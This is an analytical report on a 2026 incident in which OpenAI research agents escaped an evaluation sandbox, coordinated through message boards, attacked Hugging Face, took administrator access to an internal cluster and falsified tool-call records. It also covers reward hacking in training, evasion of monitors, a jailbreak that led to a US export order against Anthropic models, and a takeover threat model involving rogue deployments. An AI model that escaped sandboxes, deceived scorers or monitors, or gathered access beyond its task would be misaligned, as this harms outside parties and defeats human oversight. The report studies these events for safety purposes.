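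OpenAI gave only a ratio, though, so it is hard to know how reassuring the number should be. If a model attacked outside systems in 20% of such runs, to invent a figure, a 100-fold reduction would leave 0.2%, which is still 2,000 attacks in a million runs. Customers rarely set tasks like those in ExploitGym, where 198 of the 898 problems had never been solved by any OpenAI model, so the real number would be far lower, but we can't tell how much lower from the ratio alone. OpenAI also wrote that the tendency *can* fall this far, which may describe the best result and not the average one.

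The test also covers a narrow range of conditions. Companies that build products on Sol usually write their own system prompts and harnesses, so a result for ChatGPT or Codex may not apply to those products. OpenAI did not say whether the test included messages from other agents, though such messages had talked some of the July agents out of their doubts. It also did not test what happens when someone deliberately defeats the safeguards. Transformer points out that UK AISI has found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6, techniques that get past its guardrails on almost any subject. Transformer adds that models run without guardrails inside AI companies, as they did in this case.

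Sol has also gone beyond its instructions in tests run by UK AISI. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) reports that UK AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions during its hacking exercises, most by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by Sol. In its own account of the exercises, OpenAI notes that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could use the internet, which UK AISI considers a possible cause. Two actions are not many, but they make it harder to attribute Sol's behaviour in July entirely to OpenAI's test environment or to the influence of IM1.

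The finding would be least useful after a takeover attempt. A system prompt instruction works on a model that cuts corners but otherwise tends to do as it is told. A model waiting for a good chance to seize power would follow the instruction too, so both models could get the same excellent score. A developer that had caught one of its models trying to seize power therefore could not use a result like this to show that the commercial copies were safe.

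### The relative of Astra

The technical report covers the third model only briefly. On July 19, in a separate test run, its agents built on what earlier agents had left and gained administrator access to OpenAI's internal server, then to a computing cluster. They obtained credentials for several other internal systems and may have exposed part of the research infrastructure to the internet. OpenAI did not intend to release this model either, but it belonged to the same family as Astra, which the company was preparing to launch.

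OpenAI answers in one sentence that the model is distinct from Astra because the two had different post-training. The two variants of Claude Opus 4.8 support the general point that different post-training can make related models distinct, but Anthropic had tested both variants in the same situation. A related model with different post-training could be safe, but only testing can show whether it is.

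OpenAI did not extend this argument to the models derived from IM1. It stopped all of them, although some may have had further training of their own. There is a good technical reason for this stricter treatment, because a model derived from IM1 starts with weights that already contain whatever went wrong in IM1's training, whereas two models that separate before post-training may not share the fault. We can't tell how this applies to Astra because the technical report doesn't include when Astra and its relative separated.

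OpenAI's public statements defined the incident in a way that left Astra out. On July 28, the company said that no model planned for upcoming release had been involved in exploiting Hugging Face. This was consistent with what it published later, because the third model was not planned for release and had broken into OpenAI's systems, not Hugging Face's. But the update did not disclose that a relative of the next flagship had taken over one of OpenAI's own clusters.

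OpenAI did test Astra before releasing it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, in which monitors flagged Astra for serious misaligned behaviour about half as often as Sol. In other tests, Astra was better at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised task. These results are much better evidence than the argument from post-training, because they concern the model customers would use.

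But Sol is a lenient standard, given what it did in July. Astra is also harder to monitor than Sol. It is less likely to write incriminating things in its reasoning, and when OpenAI's testers told it to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. If the flags in the simulation depended partly on that written reasoning, some of the improvement could come from the monitors having less evidence to flag. OpenAI responded by adding misalignment monitoring wherever customers use Astra with tools.

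OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 46 days after a related model gained administrator access. A limited group of organisations got it first, and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reported that paying ChatGPT customers and software developers would get access within days. The technical report's account of the shutdown covers only IM1's family, so it does not make clear what happened to the related model.

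### The training pauses

OpenAI also stopped some work on models that, as far as it knew, had done nothing wrong. Right after the incident, it paused the use of its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, also disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models OpenAI planned to release. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August.

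The incident was only one of two causes of the pause. On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had critical hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Critical is the highest level in the company's safety rules, so OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Concern about Astra's abilities might have led OpenAI to slow down even if no agent had left the sandbox.

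OpenAI said the new security work brought great cost and delays to frontier research, but it gave no total. It estimated that monitoring now takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. A company spokesperson told reporters that Astra was weeks late because everything had paused after Hugging Face and OpenAI then took extra time over safety. Competitors did not have to wait, and a few days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had said that its own most capable models would not need a pause if the company followed the safeguards in its latest report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

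OpenAI announced a second pause in late September. On September 20, another internal research model had found a gap in its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot while trying to answer a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

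This pause was wider than the one in August, covering training, evaluation and the use of OpenAI's most capable models with tools. OpenAI also stopped training the model responsible and planned a new run with more alignment work, so it lost the money spent on the first run as well as the days of the pause. It again published no figure for the loss. In a later post, summarised in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company described pausing training and evaluation as a competitive disadvantage. On October 23 OpenAI said that it had resumed the work and barred internet access during frontier model training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

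The pauses are the strongest evidence that OpenAI would give up something valuable for safety. Astra was its most important upcoming product, and the company accepted a delay of weeks during which its rivals could keep working. But a delayed launch takes nothing away from existing customers. Withdrawing Sol would have taken away a product people were already using, and we can infer little from the pauses about whether OpenAI would have done that.

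### No customers, or most of the blame

| Model | Customers at the time | What it did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| IM1 and its family | None | IM1 led the attack on Hugging Face | Shut down the family and locked away the weights |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes, as the flagship | Played a smaller part in the same attack | Kept it on sale |
| Relative of Astra | None, but Astra was about to launch | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI cluster | Released Astra after delays and tests |
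| September research model | None | Contacted an outside chatbot | Ended its training and planned a fresh run |

The only family that OpenAI fully withdrew had no customers, so shutting it down lost no sales and inconvenienced only a few researchers. Withdrawing Sol would have disrupted everyone who used it, and OpenAI had no better model ready to offer them because Astra was still six weeks from release. On this reading, OpenAI chose what to withdraw based on how little it would disrupt users and sales.

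Another explanation is that OpenAI shut down IM1 because it was the main culprit. IM1 carried out the principal break-in, and the company had trained it to be unusually persistent. A developer that cared only about safety might also have shut down IM1 first and kept Sol running behind its safeguards. Both explanations predict this difference in treatment, so it barely favours either one. We would learn much more from a case in which a widely sold model did most of the damage.

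The other two models provide a little more evidence. The one in September did far less harm than Sol, yet OpenAI ended its training for good. That fits the idea that a developer will abandon a model without customers after very little harm. But OpenAI had become stricter by September, and retraining is a more natural remedy for an unfinished model than for one already on sale. OpenAI also doesn't discard every internal model that misbehaves. In another case, it paused internal use of a new model after a series of smaller incidents and rebuilt the safeguards around the model.

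The explanation based on blame fits Astra's relative least well. That model gained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems, which is closer to what a takeover would require than anything Sol did at Hugging Face. If the seriousness of the act had decided how widely OpenAI responded, we might expect it to have treated Astra's family as it treated IM1's. Instead it relied on the difference in post-training, tested Astra and released it. The tests may well have justified that decision. But OpenAI applied its widest response to the family with no commercial future, and judged models one at a time in the family that had a product about to launch.

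## One faulty research model or a fault in the training: competing explanations of the OpenAI incident

When OpenAI shut down IM1's family and kept selling Sol, it was acting on a view of what had gone wrong in July. The July events fit at least four explanations, and each would justify withdrawing a different set of models.

| Explanation | Where the fault lies | What should be withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
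| Security failure | The test environment | Nothing, once the environment is repaired |
| One over-persistent research model | IM1's weights | IM1 and the models derived from it |
| A shared training method | The rewards that shaped many models | Every model trained that way, until tests or retraining clear it |
| A step towards takeover | Capable agents working together inside the company | Internal use of the most capable models, whatever their family |

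The explanations overlap, since a weak sandbox and a badly trained model can both contribute to one break-in, and OpenAI has accepted parts of all of them. But a developer that blames the sandbox will leave its models running, so it matters how much each cause contributed.

### A failure of security

OpenAI first treated the event as a security matter. It filed its July 21 statement under "Security", with a title that described a security incident during a model evaluation. The label was natural, because OpenAI had found out only the day before that its own agents were probably the intruders.

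There is good evidence for this explanation. In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, compared the attack with that summer's incidents at Anthropic and UK AISI and found the same three conditions in all of them: some safety classifiers were off, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and there was some route to the internet. OpenAI had also failed to act on earlier warning signs, as Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

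But poor security explains how the agents got out much better than why they tried. They had been instructed to attack one target program through one specified flaw. Wijk and colleagues found no case in which an agent decided that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task. IST also reports that, according to OpenAI, earlier models had encountered the same weakness in the sandbox and given up. If so, the models had changed while the environment stayed the same. However, it is unclear which weakness OpenAI meant, because it later described the flaws the agents used in July as previously unknown.

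A stronger sandbox is worth having under any of the four explanations. But it does little for customers, because many of them give a model access to their own files and accounts so that it can do useful work.

### One over-persistent research model

The main evidence against IM1 is that about 95% of the agents in the attack were running it, while the other 5% were running Sol. IM1's training rewarded persistence and teamwork, and it took place during weeks when agents were already using a message board and reaching the internet through a flaw in an internal software store. OpenAI later searched the records of a training run that contributed to IM1 and found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common as training went on, as had the more serious kinds of unauthorised messaging. IM1 may have learned the behaviour it showed in the July attack during its training in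 May and June.

The 95% figure is IM1's share of the attacking agents, and it doesn't establish that IM1 was more prone to attack than other models. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on several models and has not published how many ran on each. About 700 agents attacked, of which roughly 665 were IM1 and 35 were Sol. If OpenAI had launched, hypothetically, 20,000 IM1 agents and 1,000 Sol agents, then 3.3% of the IM1 agents and 3.5% of the Sol agents attacked, and the two models were about equally prone to attack. If it had launched equal numbers of each, IM1 was 19 times as prone.

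A better comparison looks only at agents that had found the message board. Wijk and colleagues received 1,074 IM1 transcripts and 122 Sol transcripts from a search for such agents. If the other figures are right, about 60% of the IM1 agents on the board joined the attack, as did nearly 30% of the Sol agents. These estimates are rough because the shares are rounded and the agents arrived at different times with different budgets. They suggest that IM1 agents were more likely to join, perhaps twice as likely, but a fault confined to IM1 should not lead so many Sol agents to take part. The best defence of Sol is that IM1 agents wrote most of the messages on the board and may have drawn the Sol agents in, though being open to such influence would still be a weakness in Sol.

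OpenAI had also seen this kind of persistence before. IST describes an internal model, built for long tasks, that was told to post its results only to Slack, the workplace messaging service. It spent about an hour finding a hole in its sandbox so it could publish them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code.

The evidence only partly supports an even narrower explanation, that a few ringleaders were to blame. One agent, which called itself PHASEONE followed by a number that OpenAI redacted, sent around 10% of all the work assignments on the board while it was active. Nine of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had at some point received work that traced back to it. But it was not a main coordinator of the Hugging Face attack, and the most obvious difference between it and its predecessor on the same task was a much larger budget. Another agent with that budget might well have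 taken the same role.

Some agents refused to take part. OpenAI quotes two that saw the attack on the board and called it unethical or plainly hacking. Others took part but objected to particular steps. The agent that had found working Hugging Face credentials and built the first malicious dataset later vetoed a plan to email a researcher and ask for access to private data, because it considered this social engineering. But Wijk and colleagues found that ethical doubts rarely limited what agents did. They found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that did.

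These refusals don't help a developer choose what to withdraw, since agents that refused and agents that attacked could share the same weights. The refusals would be more useful if most had come from one of the two models, but neither OpenAI nor the investigators say how many came from each.

### A training method that many models share

OpenAI's own account of the causes is mostly about training. OpenAI names four patterns: reward hacking, persistence at tasks that seem impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. Its examples show how ordinary training can produce reward hacking.

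In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original code, though it could send inputs to a hidden copy and compare the outputs. It found a flaw that let it reach the hidden copy, pasted the original code into its answer and received a reward. In another task, an agent had to set a social media post's time, but the page had no control for this. The agent discovered that its browser had full administrator rights, used them to change the time directly and was also rewarded. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour led to the reward, so if a grader checks only the result, training will strengthen cheating along with honest work.

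This mechanism is not specific to IM1 or to OpenAI. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* provides the broadest evidence. The institute used an AI monitor to check its hacking exercises for cheating, which it defined as any shortcut that was out of scope or against the rules. Every model it tested cheated at least some of the time. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the institute tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of its runs.

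One of the institute's cases looks like a small version of the July attack. A setup error had made an exercise impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own evaluation system. The attempt did no damage, but the model made it without a message board or a crowd of other agents encouraging it.

The study is stronger evidence that the fault is widespread than that it is the same in every model. It counts both looking up a solution online and attacking the test infrastructure as cheating, so the fact that every model cheated does not mean that every model would break into another company. The study also covers only five models from two developers, although OpenAI links to it for a claim about "all current frontier LLMs". Cheating showed no clear trend as models became more capable. UK AISI concludes that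 the details of training matter a great deal, which means that some versions of the method are safer than others. A developer could therefore accept the training explanation and still judge its models one at a time.

People at other companies have been fairly open that they have the same problem. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, saying that no lab has a robust solution. He thought the right response was to act as if the incident had happened to Anthropic.

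OpenAI describes the July attack as an "outlier scenario" that needed a rare combination of impossible tasks, long persistence and messages from other agents. That combination may have been rare across all of OpenAI's work, but the individual conditions were not. Unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI had deliberately given some agents far more room to reason than its products allow. After OpenAI's repairs wiped the message board on July 6, agents set up two new ones within hours of each other on July 8, and the agent that started the second did not know about the first.

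We would expect the behaviour to recur this easily if training had taught the agents to look for such channels, but not if it were a freak accident. The repetition doesn't show whether only IM1 learned this. OpenAI says only that it found rare cases of the same behaviour in the training of "some OpenAI models", including IM1.

If the fault lies in a common training method, the logical response would be to withdraw every model trained with it until each had been tested or retrained. That could include Sol, the two cheaper models in its family, Astra and many of their competitors. OpenAI has instead put the correction into its future training. It is expanding its use of graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task and stopping safely, and is building exercises that teach models to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. Meanwhile, customers still have a model from before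 most of these changes. A wider fault strengthens the argument for a wide withdrawal but also makes it harder to carry out, because customers have no unaffected model to switch to.

### A step towards takeover

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, drew the most alarming conclusion. In a personal post that Platformer quotes, Cotra wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Cotra was describing how far the behaviour had moved from the reward hacking of six months earlier, not estimating the probability of a takeover. In a typical case of that earlier reward hacking, a single agent edited a test so that its code would pass.

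Cotra lists four ways the agents had changed: how many took part, how well they cooperated, how ambitious and long-lasting their projects were, and how much they deceived. The investigation includes examples of each. Agents continued projects after the agents that started them had stopped running. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. One group worked out how to falsify the record of their actions, so that an agent appeared to run one command while it ran another.

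Cotra argues that another jump of this size could lead agents to maintain a rogue deployment, meaning copies that keep running inside the company without its permission. The agents could then tamper with the systems meant to catch them and recruit newer, more capable models. As the company handed over more of its work, they could gradually take control of the company and of the AI that governments had come to depend on. Cotra expected agents to be capable of a rogue deployment within about six months, but this forecast does not cover whether they would try.

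The agents' motives are the main reason to doubt that July was a large step along this path. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 attackers that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 were interested in how the automated scorer worked, and for about 60% this was the main motive. The attackers already knew how to generate the right answers, but they had read a paper about the test and thought the scorer would also check how they had obtained those answers, so they looked for ways to fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so they could have passed without the attack by handing in the answers they had.

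IST likewise concluded that the agents were focused on their task and not on any broader goal. The AI risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh told Fortune (2026) that the incident showed no sign of scheming or of trying to mislead users. He said this on July 22, before anyone outside OpenAI knew about the falsified records, so he might put it differently now. The agents did falsify records to deceive an automated scorer, but the investigators found only rare and weak signs of reasoning about how to deceive people, such as giving a malicious change to Hugging Face's code a harmless description.

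Cotra's "more than 50%" is also hard to assess because there is no agreed scale, and the answer depends on which one is used. IST, for example, placed the incident at level 2 on its 0-to-5 scale for loss of control, though it did so before the investigators published, and its levels measure something different. The remaining steps may also be harder. Agents need much less skill when nobody is watching than when they must hide from people who are looking for them, and controlling a company's computers is much less than controlling a country.

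A mundane motive is only partly reassuring, though. Agents that want administrator access to pass a test still end up with it. Some agents had also stopped working on their own tasks and were gathering credentials and access because these might be useful to the group. The July attack wasn't a takeover attempt, but it shows that agents can acquire a good deal of power without wanting it for its own sake.

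If Cotra is right, the most urgent step would be to stop using highly capable models inside the company, where they can reach the systems that train and monitor their successors. A model's access would matter more than whether it belonged to IM1's family. The case for withdrawing Sol from customers would be weaker, because customers' copies have no such access. OpenAI's pauses in training fit Cotra's explanation better than its shutdown of a single family does.

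### What the outside investigation could not settle

The investigation by Wijk and colleagues is the best independent evidence about the attack, but it was not designed to choose between these explanations. The seven questions that OpenAI and the investigators agreed on did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern or how it arose in training. Answering those would help to distinguish a fault in IM1 from a fault in the training. The questions also did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and answering that would help to test Cotra's view.

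The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI decided what data to give them, could remove non-public information from their report, and limited them to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. The investigators wrote that trying not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in had affected some of their editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

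They also could not run IM1, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. Locking away a dangerous model's weights is sensible, but it ruled out the most useful experiment, which would have been to give IM1, Sol and an unrelated model the same impossible tasks, budgets and message board, and count how many agents of each joined an attack. A developer that withdraws a model family will need a secure way to keep testing it, or may never find out whether it withdrew the right models.

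The period under investigation ended on July 13, six days before agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own clusters. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Cotra about the attack, sees this as the most worrying gap. In a post quoted by Platformer, he argued that the public evidence does not rule out that agents set up lasting rogue deployments inside OpenAI, or even copied out their own weights. He doubted that they had, because he thought the consequences would be obvious by now. That inference is reasonable if the agents were reckless, but less so if they were patient.

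The records from the period were imperfect. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified tool calls (the commands an agent issues to its software). All the ones the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but a skilful falsification would be harder to find. The investigators did not learn that the technique had worked until their third visit, after OpenAI had given them a much fuller set of transcripts. The set they used for their first two drafts had covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

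The three investigators could not read most of the transcripts themselves because they were far too long, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These agents often adopted the point of view of the agents whose transcripts they read. In one case, an analysis agent did not make clear that a disguised change to Hugging Face's code was malicious. A second, asked to check, suggested that the first might have made the episode sound too worrying, because other agents on the message board had approved the change. The investigators saw no sign that Sol had lied to them but were not confident that they would have noticed. They thought its summaries might make the agents look both better intentioned and better organised than they were, so the errors could favour either explanation.

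### Who gains from each explanation

OpenAI loses least if the fault lies in one research model. IM1 had no customers, OpenAI has already locked it away, and nothing on sale would need to change. *AI #179 Part 2* reproduces a reporter's notes on remarks that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made to journalists in Congress. One line, which may not be Altman's exact words, reads "rogue model has been deactivated permanently". A listener would probably conclude that there was one bad model and that the problem was over, but Sol had also taken part.

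Blaming security would also protect the product, but it would amount to admitting that the company ignored warnings, at a time when, as IST reports, a group of state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve its records. Blaming a common training method spreads the embarrassment to competitors but casts doubt on everything OpenAI sells. The takeover explanation helps people who want AI development to slow down, and it makes work like METR's seem more necessary, so Cotra has an interest too. That interest is weak evidence of bias, because people who already think the danger is serious are the most likely to take such jobs.

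Some of OpenAI's choices look like those of a company that prefers a narrow explanation. It called the scenario an outlier and repeatedly pointed out that IM1 was never meant for release and that the tests lacked the safeguards of its products. It asked the investigators to also examine whether the test had contributed to the behaviour, while broader patterns stayed out of scope. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI left out the exact prompt it gave the agents and did not respond when asked about it. Without the prompt, outsiders can't check how much of the behaviour came from the instructions.

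Substantial evidence points the other way. OpenAI published findings that its own training had rewarded cheating and that the problem had grown during a training run, which a company trying to blame one freak model would be unlikely to volunteer. It called the incident a "warning shot" and said that today's models make loss of control possible. It invited the investigators back twice and gave them more data, which made their findings considerably worse for the company. Platformer points out that no law required OpenAI to publish this much. Some of the omissions also have an innocent explanation, because details of how a company trains its models are valuable to competitors.

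On balance, OpenAI does not seem to have hidden the broader explanation. The incentive shows more in where the company applies each explanation. When OpenAI describes how it will train future models, it treats reward hacking as a general problem that needs new graders and exercises, but when it describes the products it already sells, it stresses that July's conditions were unusual and that customers have extra safeguards. Both descriptions can be accurate, and a company that ignored revenue might write the same. But accepting a general fault costs OpenAI much less when the models that have to change haven't been sold yet.

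## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

A month before OpenAI chose which models to shut down in July 2026, the US government forced a similar decision on Anthropic. On June 12, the Commerce Department barred the company from giving foreigners access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for every customer within hours, three days after Fable 5 went on sale.

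The two products share one underlying model. Mythos 5 is unusually good at hacking, and Anthropic offered it, with fewer safeguards, only to selected organisations that would use it to defend their software. Fable 5 is for general use and has much stronger safeguards. The government said it was worried that people could get past those safeguards and misuse the model. The case is good evidence of how fast a government can act, but much weaker evidence of how it would react to a takeover attempt, because nobody accused the model of pursuing its own aims.

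### How a rule about exports cut off everyone

The order was an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department sends such letters fairly regularly, usually to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. This letter covered every foreigner. It applied to those living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, because US export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export.

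Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two powers the letter cited. One comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows the Commerce Department to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that something will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

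The law firm Mayer Brown considers this use of both powers new. An earlier rule had covered model weights, but the letter covered the model itself and treated using it over the internet as an export. The department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's powers.

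The order did not bar Americans from using the models. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. A developer that could verify nationality might have obeyed the same order and kept its American customers.

### The allegation and the reply

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors. They had found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards through prompting, and the model identified several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

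David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the fullest public account from the government's side. He wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused (Fortune, 2026). According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks was relaying what he had heard in conversations inside and outside government. But *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to pull Fable voluntarily. If these accounts are right, Anthropic could have withdrawn the model itself but declined because it thought the finding was minor.

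The government may have had a second motive. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports that officials feared an organisation linked to China had used Mythos. This concern would fit the legal power over foreign military intelligence better than a jailbreak does, and would also explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use.

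Anthropic replied the same evening. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argued that the technique was narrow, that it had revealed only minor, already known flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. The company had received only verbal evidence. It said that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases by all the leading developers.

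The statement did not mention the exploit code. Anthropic disclosed it on June 30 in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), along with results from its own tests that made the code look less alarming. Every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models. However, the post does not explain how much help the weaker models had, and a model can find a flaw much more easily when it has been pointed towards it.

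The government has never published its evidence. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the decision was based on a risk evaluation, not a phone call from Amazon. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler named the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as the body that assesses models. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers have since tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are extraordinarily strong. This suggests that the case for the order was weak, though officials may have had intelligence about China that they could not share.

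### How access came back

Access returned in two stages. On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it could give Mythos 5 to a list of trusted partners. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list had more than 100 institutions, including major companies and government agencies. The letter also allowed foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic to use the model. It did not mention Fable 5, so the public still had to wait for access.

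Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 was back the next day. According to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026), Anthropic had promised in return to look for security risks and report them, work with the government on how to release current and future models, and disclose any malicious activity involving Fable or Mythos. The department kept the right to bring the controls back if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed.

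Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. The new classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often, and some users complained that the restored model was worse than the original.

This was a local patch combined with promises of closer cooperation. The underlying model did not have to change, and neither side published a test that the model had to pass. In an August 3 letter, five senators were still asking what criteria the administration used to impose or lift such restrictions (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026).

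### Two models removed, the others untouched

Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available throughout, and the government issued no such order for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. This makes more sense if officials were worried about what a better jailbreak might unlock next, since only Fable 5 had the abilities of Mythos 5 behind its safeguards. It makes little sense if they were worried about what Fable 5 had already done for Amazon's researchers, because by Anthropic's account Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could do the same things.

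The government's treatment of OpenAI's next models supports the second reading. On June 26, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but, at the government's request, limited it to about 20 approved organisations until July. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* describes Sol as comparable to Mythos 5. Some observers had suspected the government of punishing Anthropic for its earlier dispute with the Pentagon, which Sacks denied. The request to OpenAI makes punishment a less complete explanation, although OpenAI only had to delay a launch, while Anthropic lost a product already on sale.

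So the government seems to have chosen which models to withdraw by their ability. After a takeover attempt, it would make more sense to choose by shared training. That might include weaker models from the same developer, such as the ones customers fell back on in June, and exclude an equally capable rival model with a different origin.

### What users and Anthropic lost

Most users went back to the weaker model they had been using the week before. The Next Web's *Fable 5 was beating GPT 5.5 on every major benchmark* reports that developers returned to GPT-5.5 or the earlier Opus models. Fable 5 had scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of fixing real software problems, while GPT-5.5 scored 58.6% but cost about half as much. Nobody seems to have published figures on how much demand moved to each model.

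Security teams had a stronger complaint, because they had no equal substitute for Mythos 5. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that more than a hundred technology and security executives asked the government to lift the ban. Their letter said the order had taken the best models away from defenders. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that the order had also weakened the cyber defences of US allies.

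Anthropic has not published what the suspension cost. Its revenue was running at about $47 billion a year when Fable 5 launched, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5*. At that rate the whole company would take in about $2.3 billion in 18 days, which is a rough ceiling on the direct loss. The actual loss was probably a small part of this, because the older models were still on sale and subscribers were not due to pay extra for Fable 5 until June 22.

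Investors had more reason to worry about a repeat. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) tried to measure this. Its central forecasts hardly moved, but its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would go public before late May 2027 fell from about 88% to 78%, and its pessimistic valuation fell from $750 billion to $627 billion. The pessimistic valuation recovered to about $720 billion after the order ended. These are one forecaster's estimates, but the direction is plausible. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that similar government action could happen again and significantly harm the company's reputation.

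Anthropic's revenue kept growing after the suspension. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports revenue of $16.8 billion for the third quarter, up 45% in three months. Mowshowitz considers that growth slow by Anthropic's standards, but rather than the suspension, blames unpopular Opus models, competition from OpenAI's Astra and customers' dislike of how long Anthropic keeps Fable users' data.

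Withdrawing the whole family would have cost far more. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product and its fastest-growing business, ran mostly on Opus and Sonnet models, which the order did not cover. If those models had been withdrawn too, nearly all of the $2.3 billion would have been at risk. At the third quarter's rate, an 18-day withdrawal would put about $3.3 billion at risk.

### What would be different after a takeover attempt

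The government restored Mythos 5 first to organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Letting trusted users keep a model makes sense when the danger is misuse. After a takeover attempt, restoring access in that order would be close to the worst choice, because a misaligned model is dangerous whoever uses it and could do the most damage in the systems of a power company or federal agency. Officials would still feel the same pressure to restore access to those organisations first, because those organisations would miss the model most.

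An export order would also leave a large gap in the response to a takeover attempt, because employees could still use the model inside the company, where a model seeking power would have its best opportunities. The US order did not stop Anthropic's American employees from using the models, and the June 26 letter restored foreign employees' access to Mythos 5. That access is fine if the order is meant to guard against Chinese hackers.

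The June review also shows that a check for misuse can reveal little about misalignment. The government reviewed Mythos 5 for two and a half weeks and cleared it, but in July the model harmed outsiders during UK AISI's hacking exercise. Officials had been asking whether people could misuse the model, and better safeguards against jailbreaks would not have shown how it would behave when nobody was trying to misuse it.

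The timing also made the removal unusually easy. Few companies could have rebuilt their work around Fable 5 in three days, and they still had the older models. An order against a model that hospitals and banks had used for a year would meet much more resistance, especially if it covered the models they would otherwise switch to.

### Whether the order makes a later withdrawal likelier

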